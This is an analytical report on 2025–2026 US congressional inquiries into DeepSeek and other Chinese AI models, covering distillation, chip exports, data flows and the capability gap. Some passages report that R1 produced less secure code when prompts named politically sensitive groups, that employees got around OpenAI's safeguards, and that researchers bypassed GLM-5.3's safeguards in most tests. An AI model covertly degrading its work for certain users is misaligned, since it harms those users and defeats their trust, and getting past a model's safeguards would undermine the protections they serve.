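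In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects such as the Uyghurs or Falun Gong. CrowdStrike had run the model on its own computer, and could not explain the result. The model might have been trained to sabotage users who mention these subjects, but the effect could also be an accidental by-product of training it to avoid them. In the January 2026 letter, Moolenaar acknowledged that CrowdStrike had not found the reason, yet presented the result as a model changing its output because a user was "an enemy of the CCP". The effect is dangerous for those users in either case, but investigators would need evidence from inside DeepSeek to show that it was deliberate.

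### Distillation of American models

The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to build its model, and the AI executives it had met said they had "high confidence" of this. OpenAI wrote in its letter that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning, and had used OpenAI's models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. It added that some of R1's phrases and reasoning structures resembled those of OpenAI's models.

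The resemblance is the weakest of these points. By 2025 the internet was full of text from ChatGPT, so a model could come to resemble it without anyone at DeepSeek querying OpenAI. Webster noticed that R1 tended to answer questions as if they were about the United States, and could not tell whether this came from ChatGPT or from American web pages. OpenAI's account records are stronger evidence because they show who asked for what, but they cannot show what DeepSeek did with the answers. Nolan had written in January 2025 that OpenAI might struggle to prove exactly what happened without access to DeepSeek's internal data, which the committee did not have either.

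The report also used stronger words than its evidence supports. To show that the distillation was unlawful, it quoted OpenAI's terms of use, but breaking those terms supports a claim for breach of contract. It wrote of "stolen U.S. technology" without citing any law or court ruling that makes the distillation theft. It also gave no source for its claim that DeepSeek staff bought dozens of accounts through "a sophisticated network of international banking channels".

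DeepSeek did not respond to Huot-Marchand's requests for comment. Its answer on distillation came in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. GMT8 Press quoted the paper's supplement, in which DeepSeek wrote that it "did not intentionally incorporate" synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of the base model's training. These denials do not address the charge that employees used OpenAI's models to grade answers.

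*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that R1 did not need OpenAI's reasoning. It describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, trained from the base model without worked examples. The model wrote several attempts at each question, a program checked the final answers, and training reinforced the better attempts. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

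R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so the team used thousands of written examples and further training to turn it into R1. Copied material could have entered during these steps, and DeepSeek has not published its training data. The steps raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics test, only from 77.9 to 79.8 percent, but raised its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how well a model's answers please a judge, from 24.7 to 87.6. If DeepSeek used outputs from American models in these steps, those outputs probably improved R1's style and helpfulness more than its reasoning.

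Outside researchers found the account credible. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not be certain that R1 had learned nothing from OpenAI's examples. But he thought the results of other labs' attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's method showed that the method was probably good enough without them.

American companies then produced new evidence about DeepSeek's behavior. In February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs. According to The News, OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reaching its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also wrote, in a passage quoted by Just Security, that employees had developed code to collect outputs automatically for distillation.

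Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) eleven days later. The company attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of the exchanges, less than 1 percent. Anthropic matched internet addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests, and said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others had Claude grade responses, much as OpenAI had described a year earlier. Others asked for harmless substitutes for politically sensitive questions, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects.

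DeepSeek employees were quite likely extracting outputs from American models against the rules, since OpenAI and Anthropic each described similar conduct on their own systems. However, both companies compete with DeepSeek, Anthropic also campaigns for chip controls, and outsiders cannot inspect either company's records. Their accounts are also not wholly independent, because Anthropic relied in some cases on information from industry partners. How far R1 depended on these outputs is much less clear. Anthropic did not date DeepSeek's campaign or name a model it had helped train, and Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI's memo was largely about the next generation of models.

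The doubt has largely disappeared in Congress. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the Select Committee in April that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack "to create its model R1". In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded more broadly in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress in AI "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had warned in March 2025 against treating DeepSeek's work as mere theft and propaganda. It credited the company with genuine breakthroughs, and the experiments with R1-Zero support that view.

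### Restricted Nvidia chips

The committee wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly utilizes tens of thousands of chips" that the United States restricts. Its source was SemiAnalysis, which estimated that DeepSeek probably had access to 30,000 Nvidia H20 chips and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. The committee repeated these round numbers without explaining how SemiAnalysis reached them. Access to these chips also doesn't establish that DeepSeek used them to train R1.

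Whether a purchase broke the rules depends on the chip and the date. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, and the United States banned its sale there only in 2023. The H20, half of the estimated total, was still legal to sell without a license until the week of the report, and the committee recommended controls on it. The committee did not say when High-Flyer had bought its A100s. The H100s would be the most serious matter, because US rules did not permit their sale to Chinese buyers. The committee called all of these chips "currently restricted", which made lawful purchases look much like smuggling.

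DeepSeek later described the hardware it had used. According to the supplementary material in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company ran small-scale experiments on A100s and then trained on 512 H800s, for about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1. Preparing examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total can be checked against the $294,000 that DeepSeek gave as its training cost:

- R1-Zero: 512 × 198 ≈ 101,000 chip-hours
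- R1: 512 × 80 ≈ 41,000 chip-hours
- Examples: 5,000 chip-hours
- Total: about 147,000 chip-hours, or roughly $2 per chip-hour

The base model needed far more computing. Its full training took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, according to an Nvidia record quoted in Moolenaar's January 2026 letter. At the same rate, that would cost about $5.6 million. The 10,000 H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate could in principle have done that work in under two weeks, so DeepSeek could have trained both models without any H100s.

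The calculation shows that the company's account is coherent but doesn't prove it true. Nvidia may have just repeated DeepSeek's figure. The total also leaves out failed experiments and the chips that DeepSeek needs to serve its users. Nvidia did confirm that DeepSeek's H800s arrived before the ban, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, R1's main training run used chips that Nvidia had sold legally.

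The committee's evidence of smuggling was weaker than it looked. It wrote that Singapore had charged three people over the illegal export of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but it cited a Reuters story whose headline describes a fraud case that the media had linked to Nvidia chips. A Singaporean minister said only that the servers in the case might contain Nvidia chips, according to another Reuters story in the endnotes, from March 2025. The committee cited three headlines on the case, and only the one from Tom's Hardware names DeepSeek as the buyer. It also cited a press report that the Commerce Department was investigating whether DeepSeek had illegally imported chips through Singapore. The fraud charges and the investigation are reasons to look further, but they don't establish that DeepSeek received smuggled chips.

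Nvidia's financial filings are just as inconclusive. The committee noted that Singapore had come to account for a large share of Nvidia's reported sales, while shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue. So most of the chips billed to Singapore went elsewhere, but they could have gone to China or to data centers in countries the export restrictions don't cover.

When the report came out, Nvidia replied that it followed the government's directions "to the letter". Chairman Moolenaar's January 2026 letter focused less on smuggling than on the technical help Nvidia had given DeepSeek. He conceded that nothing in the public record at the time of that help identified DeepSeek as a military contractor. He also cited Jamestown Foundation research on Chinese procurement records, which indicates that military and police bodies have begun using DeepSeek's models. Anyone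 can download those models, so the military's use of them does not show that DeepSeek works for it. According to 3DTested, Nvidia answered that it would be nonsensical for China's military to depend on American technology.

### The three-month lead

The House Select Committee on the CCP opened its report with a quotation from an unnamed "U.S. AI Executive", who dismissed talk of an 18-month American lead and said it was "closer to three months". The quotation has no endnote, and the committee did not identify the executive's company, the models being compared or the test that would show a three-month difference. Readers therefore have little way to check the estimate, and the committee did not return to it in its findings.

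The executive's three-month estimate was plausible in early 2025, since R1 came out about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. But an American AI executive may gain from persuading Congress that the race is close, for example by winning more government support or tighter limits on Chinese competitors. In spring 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, although the gap varies with the date, the models and the tests.

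### The claims as of late 2026

Several of the committee's claims combine a well-supported statement with a more doubtful one, so the table separates them.

| Claim | Committee's main source | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek sends user data to China | Company privacy policy | Confirmed | DeepSeek acknowledges it |
| The data passes through China Mobile | Feroot Security, through press reports | Untested | The committee cited links in code, not recorded traffic |
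| DeepSeek censors or distorts political answers | Promptfoo and press reports | Confirmed | NIST found the same in a comparison with American models |
| It does so in 85 percent of cases | Promptfoo | Disputed | The rate depends on the choice of prompts, and reporters got different replies |
| Employees extracted outputs from American models against the rules | OpenAI letter and unnamed executives | Partly confirmed | OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar conduct, but outsiders cannot inspect their records |
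| DeepSeek built R1 from those outputs | OpenAI letter and unnamed executives | Disputed | DeepSeek denies copying OpenAI's reasoning, and its published method may not need it |
| DeepSeek uses Nvidia chips that are now restricted | SemiAnalysis | Confirmed | DeepSeek reports using H800s and A100s |
| DeepSeek obtained chips illegally | SemiAnalysis and press reports | Disputed | Nvidia says the H800s arrived before the ban; the H100s remain unproven |
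| The US lead is about three months | Unnamed executive | Disputed | CAISI measured about eight months in 2026 |

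## Do classified briefings and company records make committee reports better evidence?

The Select Committee wrote about DeepSeek in 2025 without seeing any of the company's internal records, and it relied heavily on rivals, journalists and an analytics firm. It had better access for its next big project on Chinese models, a joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee on the use of open-weight models in American business, published on November 20, 2026. The investigators had documents from three companies that use the models, and they had received classified briefings.

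The company documents made the committees much more reliable on how American businesses use Chinese models. They added less support to the claims about theft and danger, which still depend on sources that the public mostly can't inspect. Investigators can also work without such access. In 2026, the Select Committee based *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* largely on court cases and press reports, and the Commission used open sources to study China's AI supply chain.

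### Inside three American companies

On April 29, 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican chairing the Homeland Security Committee, wrote to the rental platform Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They asked how the companies used Chinese models, why they had chosen them and what contact they had with the developers, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). In July they added the food delivery company DoorDash and asked where the models came from, whether their developers had used distillation, and whether American companies had an alternative to expensive US models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

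IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that all three companies provided documents and briefed the committees' staff. The chairmen asked by letter, but the Select Committee can issue subpoenas, so the companies had good reason to cooperate.

Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

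The committees acknowledged that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China, a point that readers of the DeepSeek report could easily miss. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so a search for payments to China would have missed both companies.

DoorDash's answers also weaken the chairmen's main comparison. In their foreword, they liken Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to "rip and replace". They argue that a model is even harder to remove, because companies can adapt and rename it until nobody knows where it came from. Anysphere's Composer 2 supports their point about tracing, since the public learned which model it was built on only after an independent developer identified it. But DoorDash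 estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, and that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A power company might find switching harder than a delivery company does. Still, DoorDash's experience suggests that removal is difficult mainly in a few deeply embedded uses.

Three companies are too few to show how common the use of Chinese models is among American companies, and the committees called them "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). For the wider economy, the committees relied on Chinese models' 41 percent share of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. That figure is good evidence that developers like Chinese models, but it doesn't measure how much American companies depend on them, because people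 all over the world use such repositories and may not deploy the models they download.

The committees' main evidence of danger came from outside the three companies. They cited researchers who had found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. They also cited NIST and an American AI developer on the cyber capabilities of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), and warned that users could remove its safeguards cheaply. That concern is serious, but it is mainly about what attackers anywhere might do with the model, and they could still use Chinese models if American companies did not.

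The investigators also reviewed Chinese military procurement records. They found a July tender for a cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and a project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The committees pointed out that major American companies use some of the same model families. The tenders are good evidence that the Chinese military wants these models, but weak evidence of a risk to Airbnb or DoorDash. The isolated network is, if anything, an example of using an open-weight model without any connection to its developer.

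Readers can look up the public research behind the joint report, but not the companies' documents or what people said at the closed roundtables. The companies could object if the committees had misdescribed them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that none immediately responded to a request for comment.

### The September 2026 advisory

The committees had stronger support on distillation than the Select Committee had in 2025. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory. The committees cited it for the agencies' assessment that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American frontier models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, as Bot Mutiny reported. The earlier case against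 DeepSeek had relied on OpenAI and unnamed executives. Unlike OpenAI, the three agencies don't sell AI models, and they can draw on intelligence and criminal investigations.

How much the advisory adds depends on where the agencies got their evidence. American developers' account records would be an obvious source, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already described theirs publicly. If the agencies mostly repeated what those companies told them, the advisory is weaker confirmation than it appears.

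The chairmen also wrote more firmly than the agencies had. In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they presented the assessment as something federal investigations "have found" and added that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The Chinese government was likely aware of what companies were doing, but it did not necessarily direct them.

The committees' broader finding is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Supporting it would require an estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would be without the extracted outputs, which a count of campaigns doesn't provide. DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment suggests that at least some of the progress was the company's own. Under the same finding, the committees cited a Forbes report that American data-labeling companies earn about $500 million a year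 selling training data to Chinese labs. They presented the figure as reported, not confirmed. If it is roughly right, Chinese developers are paying American companies for some of the material behind their progress.

### "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must"

The Select Committee released this report on April 16, 2026 (House Select Committee on China, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026). Chan and others testified at its hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" the same day, too late for their testimony to affect the findings.

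The investigators asked how Chinese companies legally and illegally get the tools, chips and models they need. They used indictments, federal rules, Chinese government documents, think-tank papers, press reports and public statements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also did some original research on the resellers who give Chinese users access to American models. Most of the sources are public, and the notes often link to archived copies, so readers can check this report more easily than the joint one.

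The legal purchases are large. China spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. Its share of the Dutch company ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines, which print circuits on chips, rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. After Washington loosened its rules in January 2026, press reports suggested that more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips could reach leading Chinese AI companies. Some Chinese companies also rent chips they can't import. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reportedly deploying about 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud company.

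On smuggling, the Select Committee listed six cases, including one in which US prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion in servers was diverted to China. Court cases are much better evidence than the estimates in the DeepSeek report, because prosecutors have to name defendants and describe particular shipments. But charges still have to be proven, and only one of the six cases had produced a guilty plea when the committee listed them.

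One of them is the Singapore case, which the House Select Committee on China had mishandled a year earlier by writing that the chips were going to DeepSeek. The committee now described a diversion of servers "to China" without naming DeepSeek as the buyer, and it did not tell readers that it had changed its account. It also included a newer allegation, that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand banned Nvidia Blackwell chips. The news site The Information had reported this, and a senior administration official had confirmed the chip use to Reuters. That is better support than an analytics firm's estimate, although the committee did not name the official and readers can't check what the official had seen.

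Elsewhere the Select Committee's confidence grew without new evidence. In 2025 it hedged its finding on DeepSeek's chips with "appears" and "reportedly", as reprinted by HSToday. In the introduction to a 2026 document, it wrote that the DeepSeek report had "revealed" that Chinese models benefited from training on restricted chips and from extracting American capabilities. Later in the same document, it correctly repeated its original judgement that distillation was "highly likely". A reader who sees only the introduction would mistake an unproven allegation for a fact established by an official report.

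The authors also repeated the weakest argument about DeepSeek's data. They found that the resellers' traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, two of China's three big state-owned carriers, and concluded that entities answerable to the Chinese state can access every prompt and output. The same reasoning would apply to a large share of Chinese internet services. A carrier can see where encrypted traffic goes but normally can't read it. The resellers are a better reason for concern, since they handle the prompts and operate under Chinese law.

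The Select Committee explained that its title used "steal" in a "broader strategic sense", and that existing law does not clearly cover some of the conduct. This was more candid than the DeepSeek report, which referred to stolen technology without defining the term. But most people who see the word in the title will never read the definition.

### The Commission's work on the AI supply chain

Three weeks earlier, the Commission had published *Two Loops*, Ngor Luong's staff paper on how China's open models and manufacturing strength reinforce each other. Luong calls the cycle of adopting and improving open models the digital loop and the build-up of industrial data the physical loop.

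Luong worked from open sources, including test results from the research group Epoch AI and prices collected by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 points on Artificial Analysis's index, but Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much. American developers still had far more computing power. The largest American training run in Luong's comparison used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 33 times the 1.5 × 10²⁵ used in the largest Chinese run.

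Luong also told readers where the evidence was uncertain. The paper labels the test scores that Chinese developers reported themselves. It puts 2025 AI investment by China's major cloud providers at under $40 billion, against at least $350 billion for four American companies, but a footnote gives another estimate of $98 billion for China. With that estimate, the American total would be less than four times China's instead of about nine times. The committee's report on DeepSeek rarely included a number that weakened its own argument.

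Papers based on open sources can still contain mistakes. Luong states in a table that DeepSeek built R1 on Qwen and Llama, which is true only of the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The paper also refers to "ChatGPT-5", confusing the product with the model much as the 2024 annual report did. Anyone can find these errors by comparing the paper with DeepSeek's and OpenAI's publications, but the public can't check a closed briefing this way.

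The Select Committee concluded that without Western equipment, chips and stolen capabilities, China "could not field a competitive AI industry". Luong argued that export controls mainly affect the digital loop, and that China might build an advantage from industrial data even if the controls worked. The Select Committee has better evidence for its narrower claim that China depends on foreign chips and tools. Luong's argument about the physical loop is more speculative, and Luong wrote only that the data "may" add up to an advantage. But the Select Committee did not test its claim about the whole industry, and a company that runs modest models in thousands of factories needs fewer advanced chips than one training a frontier model.

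The Commission returned to the subject in its annual report of November 18, 2026. Chapter 8, "Silicon to Sovereignty", covers China's attempt to control AI technology "from wafer to weights". According to Radio Free Asia, the commissioners warned that open-weight models pose data and cybersecurity risks in the United States and asked for more disclosure of where models come from. They proposed independent security assessments and time-limited authorizations for Chinese models in uses such as critical infrastructure, national security and sensitive personal data. They also want exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China won't use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs.

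Two days later, Moolenaar and Garbarino recommended barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process. The Commission's proposal fits the available evidence better, because its assessments would show whether a particular model was dangerous once a company had customized and installed it. Neither body has established this, and it is the main gap in their evidence.

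### Secret evidence and early conclusions

The joint report has a classified annex, with good reason, because publishing how an agency detected one distillation campaign could help a developer hide the next. Classified briefings can also improve the public text, because officials can warn investigators that a claim is wrong. But voters, journalists and the accused companies can't compare the annex with the chairmen's public text, as members of Congress with access can.

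The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission can also include insights from classified briefings in its public report, according to its *Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025). A reader may therefore see a conclusion without knowing that a classified briefing helped produce it.

Secrecy is a smaller problem than the chairmen's freedom to choose which parts of a briefing to use. Nothing obliges them to publish the parts that weaken their case. They had also committed themselves to a view while they were still asking the companies for information. Their April letter to Airbnb described "large-scale theft" by Chinese developers (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). The same day, they declared that Airbnb's and Anysphere's decisions "threaten critical infrastructure" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce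 Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026).

The inquiry does seem to have changed the chairmen's view of why companies use Chinese models. In July, they wrote to DoorDash that they recognized the appeal of lower costs, competitive capabilities and greater customization (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). By November, one of their five findings was the lack of a competitive American alternative, and their first recommendation was to build one. Their accusation of theft did not change. The September advisory supports part of that accusation, so they may have been right in April, but the inquiry is not an independent test of the accusation because it began by assuming it was true.

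Minority staff could provide some protection, because they can object when a chairman uses a briefing selectively. The Select Committee's Republican and Democratic leaders released the DeepSeek report together. Two Republican chairmen released the joint report and provided its foreword, and its table of contents lists no minority views. *Buy What It Can* describes two earlier Select Committee reports as bipartisan but does not call itself bipartisan, and its announcement names no member of either party. The Commission's design gives neither party's appointees a majority, and its chair and vice chair each gave an opening statement on the 2026 report. Luong's paper is the work of a staff member, not of either party.

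### Sources with something to gain

American AI developers supplied much of the evidence on distillation, and several of the recommendations would help them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities. Two months later, the Select Committee recommended that Congress direct the Commerce Department to evaluate the same three companies for the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Anthropic may well have named the right companies, but it could see only what happened on its own systems. The Select Committee also noted that Google had found distillation attacks that were not limited to China.

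The parties' interests differ. A national program to build American open-weight models could fund some developers and give others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, a cheap new competitor. DoorDash gains from cheap Chinese models, so it has a motive to play down the risks. Its motives are less clear when it describes how hard the models are to replace, because a company that wants to avoid a ban would stress the difficulty of switching, while one that wants to look independent of China would call it easy. Critics of the inquiry have interests too. In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is still reasonable, since the committees themselves found that low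 prices were driving adoption.

Investigators often have to ask interested companies for evidence because only those companies hold the records. Relying on a company is riskiest when it also helps determine the rule. *Buy What It Can* recommends that Congress treat adversarial distillation as a controlled transfer of technology. Its proposed definition would cover any extraction that violates a developer's terms of service prohibiting the use of outputs to build a competing AI system. OpenAI and Anthropic write those terms, so they could change what counts as a violation of US export rules by editing their contracts.

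## How far behind is China, and is it trying to build AGI?

In the joint report, Moolenaar and Garbarino rejected the assumption that Chinese models remain "safely six months behind the American frontier" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. The Commission's case for an AGI program also depended on China being close behind, and on China wanting AGI. Researchers outside Congress measured the capability gap many times in 2026, and their estimates range from about two months to about ten. China's aims are harder to establish, and specialists disagree about them.

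### Counting the months

To measure the gap, a researcher picks a test, takes a Chinese model's score, finds the first American model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between the two dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1. The lag then depends on the end date:

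- October 23, when Moonshot began selling access to the model online, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*: 52 days
- November 4, when Moonshot published the weights: 64 days
- December 3, when Raschka did the sum: 93 days

The last of these gives the headline figure of about three months. It measures the age of the best open-weight score, so it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The other two are better measures of how quickly Moonshot caught up. None of them predicts when an open-weight model will reach 368, the score with which Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on December 3.

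The answer also depends on what counts as catching up. SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. But DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on the firm's composite of four tests and GPT-4o scored 95.5, so under Raschka's rule DeepSeek V3 would not yet have caught up.

How far open-weight models lag is not quite the same as how far China lags. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, further behind than Kimi. Chinese companies can also keep their strongest models closed, and if they do, comparing only open-weight models makes China look further behind than it is.

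Unreleased models are a bigger problem because, as Raschka notes, labs may have reached these scores earlier in private. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 but gave it only to trusted cyber defenders (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Public release dates therefore don't show when an American company first had a model that good. Kuiken wanted Americans to assume that China's best models are "behind the curtain", but some of America's best are also withheld from the public, and public scores can't show which country is holding back more.

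### Why the tests disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind leading US models on the tests DeepSeek reported, and about eight months behind on the tests CAISI ran in April 2026. It looked roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on DeepSeek's list, but performed like the older GPT-5 on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its list in advance, so it did not choose tests after seeing where the model scored poorly.

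The results varied widely by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, above Opus 4.6 at 92. On unpublished questions from ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test, DeepSeek's model scored 46 percent, compared with 63 for Opus 4.6 and 79 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test CAISI built, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, the three models scored 44, 60 and 78 percent, respectively.

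To turn such results into one number, CAISI adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. It reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of tasks that DeepSeek's model fails half the time. Two models only months apart can differ greatly in how reliably they complete hard tasks.

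CAISI gave equal weight to mathematics, natural science, abstract reasoning, software engineering and cybersecurity. That is a reasonable choice, but the gap nearly disappears if only mathematics is counted.

The measured gap seems to depend as much on whether a test's questions are public as on its subject. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared open and closed models on 17 tests and found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Public questions can leak into training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on a familiar test, so the private results are probably closer to how the models would handle new problems. The estimates also depend on the score threshold. A reader calculated in the discussion of the post that DeepSeek V4 Pro could count as five months behind or eight to nine,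 depending on the threshold used.

Estimates of China's lag can differ widely even for a single model, as they did for Moonshot's Kimi K3. When it came out in July 2026, it ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the model had "all but erased" the American lead. But on the broader index that Raschka used, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

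Kimi K3 was much further behind at hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes gave models 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so ordinary customers would not have got the same help from them.

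The overall gap between open-weight models and the frontier has been fairly steady. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. On a visual test about assembling IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind. For cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 stood on Epoch's cyber index.

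| Model | Measured by | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | General index | About 3 months on December 3 |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Five subjects | About 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
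| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

On these figures, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind on a broad index, and probably six to eight months behind on difficult or unfamiliar work. The unnamed executive whom the Select Committee quoted in 2025 could have supported "three months" with one set of tests, but the estimate would have been badly wrong on another.

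### The joint report's six-month claim

The chairmen supported their statement with a comparison from "an American frontier AI developer", which matches what Anthropic published in September. They wrote that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber exploits (programs or techniques that take advantage of software flaws) at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier.

Six months falls in the middle of the independent estimates for cybersecurity. CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 supports the chairmen's claim, Epoch's result for GLM-5.3 slightly contradicts it, and AISI's range is consistent with either. The chairmen were right that nobody should count on a six-month lead in cybersecurity, but the only comparison they gave readers was the five-month one, from a competitor of Z.ai.

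The more important word in their sentence is "safely". An attacker needs only a model that is good enough to break into a particular system, not the best one available. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before the fix reaches users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from such fixes to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. These attacks would be just as dangerous if GLM-5.3 were seven months behind the American frontier instead of five.

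A lag still gives defenders time to find and repair flaws. With early access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models were widely available. The Chinese models also have limits. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI pointed out that the network had no active defenders.

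### Companies that want AGI

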